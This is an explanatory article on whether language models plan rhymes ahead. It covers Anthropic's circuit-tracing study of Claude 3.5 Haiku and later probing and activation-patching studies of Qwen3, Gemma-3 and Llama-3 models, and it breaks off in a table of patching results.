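# Testing whether open-weight language models plan their rhymes ahead

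## The rhyme-planning result for Claude 3.5 Haiku

A large language model plans a rhyme when it represents the word that will end a line of verse before it writes the rest of the line, and that representation then shapes the line. A model that improvises chooses the rhyme only when the rhyming word is due. Both processes can produce the same couplet, so to tell them apart researchers have to examine, and usually alter, the numbers the model computes as it runs.

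The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), they reported that the model represents candidate rhyme words at the end of one line and writes the next line to lead to one of them. Because nobody outside Anthropic can inspect that model, other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, read and change. Most of this work uses Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

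Verse is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also make sense. A model that does not plan the rhyme may reach the end of the line with no word that does both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, reports that Claude planned its rhymes. The researchers had expected improvisation, which training on next-word prediction seems to favour, and had set out to show that Claude did not plan.

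### How a model produces a line of verse

The central experiment uses a single couplet. The prompt has a heading, "A rhyming couplet:", and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Language models work on tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special characters, including the line break after the first line. In next-token prediction, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The Anthropic team picked the most probable token each time, so "starving rabbit" is the model's default ending for this prompt.

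The models discussed here are transformers, which have a stack of layers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that each layer reads and adds to. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because the layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it. In the carrot couplet, the word "it" and the line break each have their own series of hidden states, one per layer.

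Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the line break could copy the sound of "it" to that position. The MLP works within a single position, where it could combine that sound with information about the carrot from the first line to produce a representation of "rabbit".

The line break matters because attention heads draw only on the current token and earlier ones. When the model processes the line break, it has not yet written any of the second line. If the hidden states there contain "rabbit", the model has represented that word before writing the six words that precede it.

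### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Hidden states are hard to interpret directly. Individual MLP neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train auxiliary models to break activations down into features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to represent one concept, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it".

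A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active ones. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP layer: it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, again through a small number of active features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give one pair of formulas that covers both:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

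Here $h$ is the input vector and $z$ lists the activation of every feature, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training. The output $\hat{y}$ should match $h$ in a sparse autoencoder and the MLP's output in a transcoder. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times as long or more, so it can have separate entries for "rabbit", "habit" and "green".

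The formulas also explain why a researcher can use one feature both to detect a concept and to promote it. To find out whether "rabbit" is present at the line break, the researcher reads its entry in $z$. To push the model toward rabbits, the researcher adds the matching column of $W_{dec}$ to the hidden state while the model runs, which is called steering.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku the team used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, compute the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ as a sum over the features of every layer up to that point:

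$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations computed at layer $\ell'$. Training reduces the error of this estimate and penalises feature activity at the same time. The practical gain is a simpler picture. If several layers in a row merely amplify a "rabbit" signal, a set of ordinary transcoders yields a chain of near-identical features, while a CLT can fold the chain into one. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstructions had a normalised error of 21.7%.

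An attribution graph uses these features to describe how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. The researchers first replace the MLPs with the CLT. They then record the attention patterns from the original run, meaning how strongly each head drew on each position, and hold those patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that normalise the hidden states. Wherever the CLT's output differs from the true MLP output, they insert the difference as a fixed correction, an "error node" that nobody can interpret. After these steps every direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and its size is simply

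$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a "rhymes with it" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 toward "rabbit". It then contributes 1 to the input of the "rabbit" feature, and the sum of all such contributions, if it passes a threshold, determines how active "rabbit" becomes.

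A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that most influence the output, which removes about nine in ten nodes but loses roughly 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The "rabbit" box in a published diagram is one such group.

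### Tracing back from "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues traced a graph back from "rabbit" and found important parts of the circuit at the line break, before the second line begins. They had initially hypothesised that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised its rhymes. If it had, the graph should have shown two influences combining at the end of the second line. Rhyme features would have favoured words that sound like "grab it", and meaning features would have favoured something that goes with hunger and carrots.

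Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features for whole candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate features feed into "say 'rabbit'" features at the final position before the rhyme, which raise the probability of the "rabbit" token. The fuller graph also contains some odder features. Some promote pieces of the sound, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". A late-layer feature lowers the probability of "rabbit" just as the word is due, while raising the probabilities of "ra" and "bit". The team saw late-layer features like this in many graphs and suspects that they regulate the model's confidence, but is unsure.

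The presence of "habit" means that the model represents more than one possible ending. Lindsey and colleagues count this as a sign of planning, since a model that was only predicting its own output early would need to represent just one.

All this describes the replacement model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku itself may compute the rhyme differently. Any information about "rabbit" at the line break has to reach the end of the second line through attention heads. The graph includes that transfer, but because it treats attention patterns as fixed, it doesn't explain why the heads attended to the line break. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model and observing what it writes.

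### Steering at the line break

The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same prompt and altered features at the line break. They suppressed a feature by clamping its activation to a negative multiple of its usual value, and injected one by switching it on where it had been inactive. They did this with features for planned words and for rhyme sounds, and both kinds of change strongly affected the probabilities of the final word.

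In the two clearest cases Anthropic describes, suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a different line ending in "habit", and injecting "green" led it to write a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

Suppression acts on something the model had computed for itself, and the replacement was the other candidate from the graph, so the outcome closely fits the proposed mechanism. Injection shows that the model's state at the line break can control the ending, even against the rhyme. If a separate process at the end of the line enforced the rhyme whatever came before, the line should not have ended in "green". But the model had not come up with the injected word itself, so injection alone cannot show that the model normally chooses endings this way.

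In a further experiment, the team steered against "rabbit" and "habit" and toward "green" at each token position, one at a time, and recorded the probability that the final token would change. Steering had an effect only at the line break, which was also the only position where the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active.

This is the clearest evidence in the study, because it ties the effect to one token that precedes the whole second line. The "green" feature worked less well right before the final word. That fits the graph, in which features for the word itself act at the line break and separate "say" features act at the end. The "green" feature came from another poem and is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it seems to be an ordinary word feature with no special role in poetry.

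The published sweep covers only one poem. It supports an exact claim about the carrot couplet but is much weaker evidence about verse in general. This is one reason why Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, chose to repeat the sweep on open-weight models.

### The words before the rhyme

A model could store "rabbit" from the line break onward but not use it until the last word of the line. To check for this, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second attribution graph, this time for "like", the fourth word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

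The same "rabbit" features from the line break appear in this graph. They promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and favour the word "like". A simile lets the line move from a man's hunger to an animal. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used a different transition that suited "habit".

Researchers now distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the model also uses the representation to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Both appear in the carrot couplet, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) later turned them into formal conditions. The paper also contrasts the Claude study with previous work on language models. Earlier researchers had mostly shown that they could decode upcoming words or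 topics from a model's activations, but a model can carry information that it never uses. Lindsey and colleagues changed the representation, which changed both the final word and the words before it.

They then repeated the interventions and let the model write the entire second line from scratch, with 500 samples per experiment, to estimate how often each final word occurred. The lines changed in structure as well as in their endings, building up to the new word. The interventions therefore did more than force an unrelated word onto the end of an otherwise unchanged line.

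To test more than the carrot poem, the team drew a random sample of 25 poems and injected two features, "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A first line about the silver moon and its "gentle light" originally led to "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results are clumsier, such as a couplet about boxes of books in which the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit" and the metre is weaker.

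The 70% success rate would mean about 35 successes in 50 attempts if each poem received each word once, but Lindsey and colleagues don't break the result down by word. They also don't report how often these lines end in "rabbit" or "green" without injection, though this matters little because hardly any poem about moonlight or books would end in "rabbit" unprompted. The scoring is less clear. One example presented as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests either that they counted loosely or that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as much as the word.

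More importantly, the 70% figure measures how often researchers could impose an ending, not how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans one. The nearest figure for planning is in a note to the study, which says the team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. For the other poems, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the CLT may have lacked a feature for the planned word, which is quite possible given its reconstruction error, or that the model may not always plan. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan about half of its couplets or considerably more.

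The choice of case studies also affects how far the result generalises. The team judged that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it published the ones that worked, describing them as existence proofs. The carrot couplet is a strong existence proof, since the graph, the suppression test, the sweep and the resampled lines all support the same conclusion. It doesn't show how common the mechanism is, even within this one model.

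### Why outsiders could not repeat it

Every step of the experiment requires reading or overwriting the model's hidden states. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, and customers who use them through its service receive text, not hidden states. The 30-million-feature CLT is also private. Without it, an outside researcher who had the weights would still have no "rabbit" feature to look for at the line break.

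The published account also omits details that a close replication would need. Jacopin points out that the poem study gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and that its figures are interactive displays without printed numbers. The strengths matter because the experimenters choose them, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so they used negative multiples, and they often injected features at levels well above those that occur naturally. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra strength compensates. They may well be right, but without the strengths a reader cannot tell how strongly the team had to steer the model to change "rabbit" to "green".

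Anthropic has since reported a similar finding for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that converts an activation into readable text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations this method produced for a simple couplet show Opus 4.6 planning in advance to end its rhyme with "rabbit". Opus 4.6 is also closed, so this result doesn't make the claim any easier for outsiders to check.

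### The open tools of May 2025

Outsiders could apply the method to other models, though training a CLT from scratch is a serious but not prohibitive obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. They estimated about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, using 5 million features and more training data. Saving all the activations in advance for a billion tokens of training on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take over 130 terabytes of storage, according to a review of replications from several laboratories, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

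On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released a software library that spared most researchers this work. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that the library generates attribution graphs for open-weight models, displays them for labelling and sharing, and lets users change feature values and see how the output changes. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research, a separate group, built it into Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph without writing code. The first supported models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Anthropic gave multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations as examples, but not verse.

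The circuit-tracer library began with per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP, and added CLTs later. By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, along with CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B, which also runs on a free cloud service.

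To show that the tools could recover a known result, Hanna and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to repeat another experiment from the Claude study. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate "Texas" feature. The researchers multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their original value, applying both changes in layers 16 to 21. The top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 0.44, to "Sacramento", at 0.30. Anyone can rerun this test at the stated strengths, which isn't possible with the poem experiment.

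Other groups took up the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library, and the company Goodfire built an internal version. According to the review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, Neuronpedia had over 7,000 graphs, and the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The review also reported that error nodes often obscured the important part of a circuit, and that the behaviours studied in small models were usually less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open CLTs are also much smaller than Anthropic's. The one in the Dallas test has 2.5 million features, a twelfth of the number Anthropic had when it found "rabbit" at the line break.

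## Criteria that separate planning from improvisation

The open tools let outsiders look for planned rhymes, but researchers still had to decide what counts as a plan. Five studies of open-weight models have set out criteria, which differ enough that the same measurements can be evidence of planning under one definition and of improvisation under another. The studies disagree about what the model has to represent, what that representation has to change, and at which token it has to occur.

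### Information a model carries and information it uses

Hanna and Ameisen use a counting example to argue against earlier studies that treated successful decoding as evidence of planning. Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, only ever adding 2 to the last number. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, to predict from the state at "4" what the model will print three numbers later. The probe would be right every time, since the answer is always the current number plus six, even though the model doesn't need to represent 10 before it has printed 8.

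Forward planning, their first condition, therefore requires a representation that causes the later word or concept, with at least one other token in between.

In real models too, a probe can decode a coming word from hidden states that have little effect on which word the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen asked several models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. For some of the models, probes could identify the coming animal fairly well from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They then replaced those states with the ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Each model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

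A causal test can also mislead if nobody checks what the representation stands for. In the counting model, replacing the hidden states at "4" with those from "40" would make it print 42, 44 and 46 instead of 6, 8 and 10. This would change the number three steps later and both numbers before it, even though the model has no plan. The case fails Hanna and Ameisen's condition only because the state at "4" represents the current number and not 10.

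*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the two kinds of evidence separate names. A token position and layer contain a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word substantially better there than at other positions. That same location is a *causally active planning site* if activation patching, which replaces its hidden state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme, substantially redirects the ending toward that rhyme. Ma and Rui distinguish the two because the line break could encode the rhyme just by attending to the last word of the first line, without any later step using that information. They set no numerical threshold for "substantially" in either definition.

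*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines "forward planning" more weakly than Hanna and Ameisen do. Under its definition, a model plans if it creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later ones. Only "successful" planning also requires that the representation help cause the goal tokens and that the words in between make those tokens more likely. Because the definition refers to properties, the goal can be a whole rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "light", and a model can plan before it has selected a specific word.

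### The words before the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen's other example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, even if the model could not name it.

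Their second condition, backward planning, excludes this case. It requires the representation to also cause a context that licenses the planned word, meaning words that prepare for it. The article in "an accountant" qualifies because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. In the animal stories, one typical continuation introduced "a small, curious fox". Many animals can be small and curious, so those words are not evidence that the model was preparing for a fox. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when a model meets both conditions.

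Maar and colleagues define backward planning as the use of a planning representation to generate the words before the goal. It counts as successful if those words raise the likelihood of the goal, which is close to licensing but makes it a matter of degree. Let $c$ be the original middle of the second line, and let $c'$ be the middle the model writes when researchers steer it toward a new rhyme family $R$. Both groups are then looking for roughly

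$$P(R \mid c') > P(R \mid c)$$

To estimate how much the second line's words contribute to the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line, continue to steer toward the new rhyme, and compare how often the model completes each version with it. Maar and colleagues delete the first line and have the model write the last word again, so only the second line's words can suggest the rhyme. A positive result is easier to interpret in Maar and colleagues' test. In Hanna and Ameisen's, the steered state can supply the rhyme by itself, which may hide a modest contribution from the words.

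Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a procedure for individual sparse-autoencoder features. They first require future-token encoding. To check for it, they multiply the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores, and see whether the future word is among the top few tokens. They then test for precursor influence. They subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the hidden state at an earlier token, let the model write on from there, and look for three changes:

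1. The next token is different.
2. At least one token between the next token and the future word is different.
3. The future word no longer appears in the output.

A feature that passes both tests is a planning feature. Nainani and colleagues class a feature as improvisation if it encodes the future word but influences that word only from the position just before it. They label a case "can't say" when the word already appears in the prompt or when steering produces nonsense.

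This procedure is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition because it requires the middle words to change but doesn't require that the original ones set up the word that disappeared. A line could therefore pass if steering merely disrupted it. The procedure is stricter in requiring a specific future token, so a plan for the sound "-ight" with no word attached could fail. Read literally, it also excludes "an accountant", which Hanna and Ameisen treat as a central example of planning, because when "an" is the next token, there is no token between it and the noun. Nainani and colleagues don't present their definitions as complete, and they list the assumptions behind them, including that a feature which promotes a word in this way is related to that word.

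### Where the plan has to be

Jacopin splits the Claude 3.5 Haiku result into three claims that researchers can test separately. Position specificity (C1) is the claim that an intervention works at a single token position and does nothing elsewhere. Site identity (C2) is the claim that this position is the line break, well before the rhyme. C3 is the claim that features for the planned word are active at that site before the model writes the line.

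C1 alone is compatible with improvisation. If researchers push a model toward "green" as it chooses the final word, it may well write "green" even if it had planned nothing. Jacopin's earlier study described its position sweeps as a replication of the Claude sweep, but the position that worked was the last token of the prompt, right next to the rhyme. That result supports C1 but leaves C2 and C3 open.

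These criteria work well for deciding whether a model does what Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but less well for identifying planning in general. A model that kept its plan on two tokens could fail C1. This is realistic, since Maar and colleagues found attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that draw on both the last word and the line break. A model that worked out "rabbit" at the last word itself would fail C2. None of the three claims covers the words leading up to the rhyme, for which Lindsey and colleagues had separate evidence.

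### Why an effect at the last word is ambiguous

If researchers replace the hidden state at "Texas" with the one from "California", a model that can recall state capitals should answer "Sacramento". This doesn't show that the model had computed either capital at that token, because it could do so later by attending back to the hidden state there. Experiments on the last word of a couplet's first line have the same problem, which accounts for much of the disagreement over open-weight models.

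Rhyme makes the problem worse because the two line endings share a sound. Suppose the first line is "The sailor watched the fading light". If the hidden state at "light" encodes "-ight", the model may be planning the next line's rhyme or only representing the word it just read, and the state alone is not enough to tell which.

A model that improvises writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme. Near the end, an attention head attends to "light" and copies its sound forward, and the model picks a word to match. If researchers patch in the state from a line ending in "day", the head copies "-ay" instead, and the model ends with "away" or "bay". The patch changes the rhyme by changing the model's representation of the first line, much as editing the prompt would. Hanna and Ameisen describe a circuit of this kind in Qwen-3 models.

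Maar and colleagues argue that intervening at an early position would not predictably change a later word if the early position held no planning representation for it. The improvising model is a counterexample, so a high success rate for steering at the first line's last word cannot by itself establish a plan, though their case also rests on measurements of the words in between. Ma and Rui's definition has a similar gap because, as worded, it would count that last word as a causally active planning site even in an improvising model. In practice, they describe such models as conditioning on the rhyme word and look to the line break for evidence of planning.

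An effect at the last word does not count against planning either. In the Claude sweep, Lindsey and colleagues steered only features for whole words, so they did not test a change of sound at "it". Such a change might well have altered the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku too.

An effect at the line break is stronger evidence of planning. That token has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier tokens. If changing that information changes the rhyme, the model can use it from a position where Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to hold its plan. But the line break might hold only a copy of the first line's sound, which the model uses when it produces the rhyme. Ma and Rui also leave open whether a model uses the line-break state in normal operation or responds to it only when researchers patch in a new one.

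The words between the two rhymes provide stronger evidence. If a model uses the first line's sound only at the end of the second line, changing that sound should not affect the second line's earlier words. If those words do change, the intervention affected the model before it reached the rhyme, although the reason may be meaning rather than rhyme, since a line about "day" can lead to different words from a line about "light". The evidence is most convincing when the changed words also make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen found that steering larger Qwen-3 models changed the middle words without clearly making the new rhyme easier to reach, so researchers need to test for both effects.

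### One result under five definitions

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers test a model on 100 couplets like the sailor's. A probe predicts the second line's final word well from the last word of the first line and from the line break, but poorly from later tokens. Patching the first line's last word produces the new rhyme in 80 couplets. Patching the line break, or any other token in the prompt, produces it in 2, the same as with no patch. After the last-word patch, the middle of the second line often changes, but the new words don't make the new rhyme more likely. Features that promote the second line's final word are active only just before it, and suppressing them there removes the word.

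Several published results on open-weight models look broadly like this one, which researchers could accurately report as either forward planning or improvisation, depending on their definition.

| Study | What it requires | Verdict on the imagined result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation that causes the later word and also causes a context that licenses it | Forward planning, if the rhyme sound counts as the planned concept. No backward planning, so no latent planning. |
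| Maar and colleagues | Forward: early encoding of the goal's properties. Backward: use of that encoding for the words in between. Successful: the encoding helps cause the goal, and those words make it more likely. | Forward planning with a causal effect, and some backward planning because the middle words change. Not successful planning, because they don't favour the new rhyme. |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature that encodes the future word and, when suppressed early, changes the next token and an intermediate token and removes the word | Improvisation, because the features for the word act only just before it. |
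| Ma and Rui | Planning-compatible representation: the rhyme word is unusually decodable. Causally active site: patching redirects the rhyme. | Planning-compatible representations at the last word and the line break. Patching works only at the last word, so the model conditions on the rhyme word. |
| Jacopin | C1: one effective position. C2: that position is the line break. C3: features for the planned word are active there. | C1 holds among the prompt tokens. C2 and C3 do not, so the result is compatible with improvisation. |

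## Whether models store the rhyme at the line break and whether they use it

Ma and Rui tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to find out whether the hidden state at the line break contains rhyme information and whether the model uses it. Linear probes detected rhyme information at the line break in the largest model of each family. Altering the line break through activation patching often changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B.

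### Reading a coming word with a linear probe

A linear probe takes a hidden state $h$ and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the word in question. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, which yields one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(s)_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

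Here $s_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If only three words were possible, with scores of 2 for "night", 1 for "light" and 0 for "appear", their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

To train a probe, researchers run a language model on many texts, save its hidden states at one layer and position, and record which word the model went on to write. They adjust the probe's $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability the probe gave to that word, and leave the language model unchanged. If the probe predicts the word well on new texts, the hidden state contains information about the word in a form that weighted sums can extract.

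### Earlier searches for future text

This kind of probing is older than the Claude study. *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023) decoded upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. According to Nainani and colleagues, its probe could decode tokens up to four positions ahead, though only from some layers. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) probed the model's representation of a prompt for properties of the whole answer, such as its length or the character a story would feature. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) decoded the equivalent of at least five tokens of future text from small models. Under its definition, a model plans at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. The definition does not specify a mechanism.

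Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' animal-story experiment, in which models continue the opening sentence of a children's story. Their probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, chose among the four most common animals and worked about as well on Llama-3 8B as in the original study. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. Yet when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the hidden states of the last prompt token, the models kept their original animal in over 70% of cases.

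This is good evidence that the decodable information at that token did not control the choice. It is weaker evidence that the models had made no choice by then, because a model could have worked out the same animal again from the story's opening sentence, which was still available. Experiments on the line break have the same limitation, since the first line's last word remains available too.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes altogether, partly because a probe's score depends on what the probe itself can learn. They compressed the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, did the same for the final-layer state at each later token, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From the counts they estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about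 the other:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero when the two codes are independent. In small GPT-style models trained on an artificial grammar, the information shared between the prompt and later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In models that had to find a short route through a graph, the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate step than with the first, as expected if they solved the route backwards.

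Some graphs had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction gave one correct route, its prompt states still had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct route as with the decoy. For longer routes the ratio was 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly represents an ending it doesn't use when its "habit" features are active alongside "rabbit".

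### What the probes found in couplets

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects and removed the second lines. Each model they studied then wrote its own second line, always choosing the most probable token. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 of these couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe was trained to predict the rhyme word, the final word of the model's second line, from the hidden state at one layer and position. They recorded whether the rhyme word was among the probe's five most probable tokens, and used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the probe's prediction rhymed.

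As a control, they also trained probes on 1,200 passages of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead these probes did no better than guessing by word frequency. In the couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately than the control probes predicted words eight tokens ahead.

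The probes did well at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but much worse at the tokens after the line break, even though those are closer to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured the line break's advantage by subtracting the accuracy at the first token of the second line from the accuracy at the line break and taking the largest difference across layers. In Gemma-3, the advantage rose from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the 95% intervals for the advantage included zero, while the largest model in each family showed a clear advantage. Choosing the best layer after the fact inflates small differences, so 0.11 may be an overestimate, but this is unlikely to account for 0.38.

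It's less clear what the probes detected. Ma and Rui point out that accuracy at the last word and the line break varies across layers differently from accuracy at later tokens, and take this as a sign of specialised computation. But the general-text control can't rule out that attention just copied the last word's sound to the line break, because ordinary prose has no fixed relation between one word and another eight tokens later. In a couplet, if the first line ends in "fright", then "night", "light" and "sight" are reasonable guesses for the end of the second.

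A stricter control would be a predictor that receives only the last word of the first line. If the line-break probe did no better, its success would not be evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme word. The probes are also large for the amount of data. $W$ has about 1.4 billion entries, because a Gemma-3-27B hidden state has 5,376 numbers and the vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, and it is trained on 1,000 couplets. Testing on separate couplets guards against memorisation of individual couplets. But if the same line endings recur in the training and test sets, a probe could still learn which rhyme the model usually gives for each ending.

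In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed four open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters while the models wrote stories. At the end of each event, the probes predicted whether coming events would involve a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline based only on how common each type of change was. But they beat predictors trained on only the text so far for just the next event. Much of the probes' success at predicting later events may therefore come from information already in the text.

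Another problem is that a probe close to the word it predicts may detect only that the word is about to appear. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer. A probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. This matters less at the line break, which is far enough from the rhyme word. The more serious alternative explanation there is that the probe detects the word the model has just read.

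### Activation patching on "fright" and "fear"

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information at a given position. Ma and Rui took two prompts that were identical except for the word that sets the rhyme. In one of their pairs, the first prompt is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break and the words "and hoped that". The second has "fear" in place of "fright". To patch the line break at layer 33, for example, they would:

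1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the hidden state at the line break after layer 33.
2. Run the model on the "fright" prompt and, when it reaches the same layer and token, replace its hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers and tokens use the replaced state, and sample the rest of the second line.
4. Check whether the line rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright".

When they patched the last word itself at an early layer, one model completed the line with "and hoped that someone would appear".

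The words in each of the five pairs have similar meanings: "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". A patch therefore changes the sound of the line ending much more than the subject of the poem. This helps because switching between unrelated words could change the ending through their meaning rather than their sound.

The result also depends on the layer, because attention heads in each layer read what the layer below produced. Suppose the sound of "fright" stays at that word's position until layer 50, where later tokens read it. Patching "fright" at layer 40 would still change the rhyme. If the sound has instead been copied to the line break by layer 30 and later tokens read it from there, patching "fright" at layer 40 is too late, but patching the line break should change the rhyme.

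Ma and Rui sampled 20 completions for each pair, 100 in all, at every layer and position. They also ran a version that replaced the states in all layers at once. The table gives the results of that version, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% (9–23) | 2% (1–7) |
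| Qwen3 4B | 42% (33–52) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% (43–62) | 2% (1–7) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% (28–47) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% (69–85) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |
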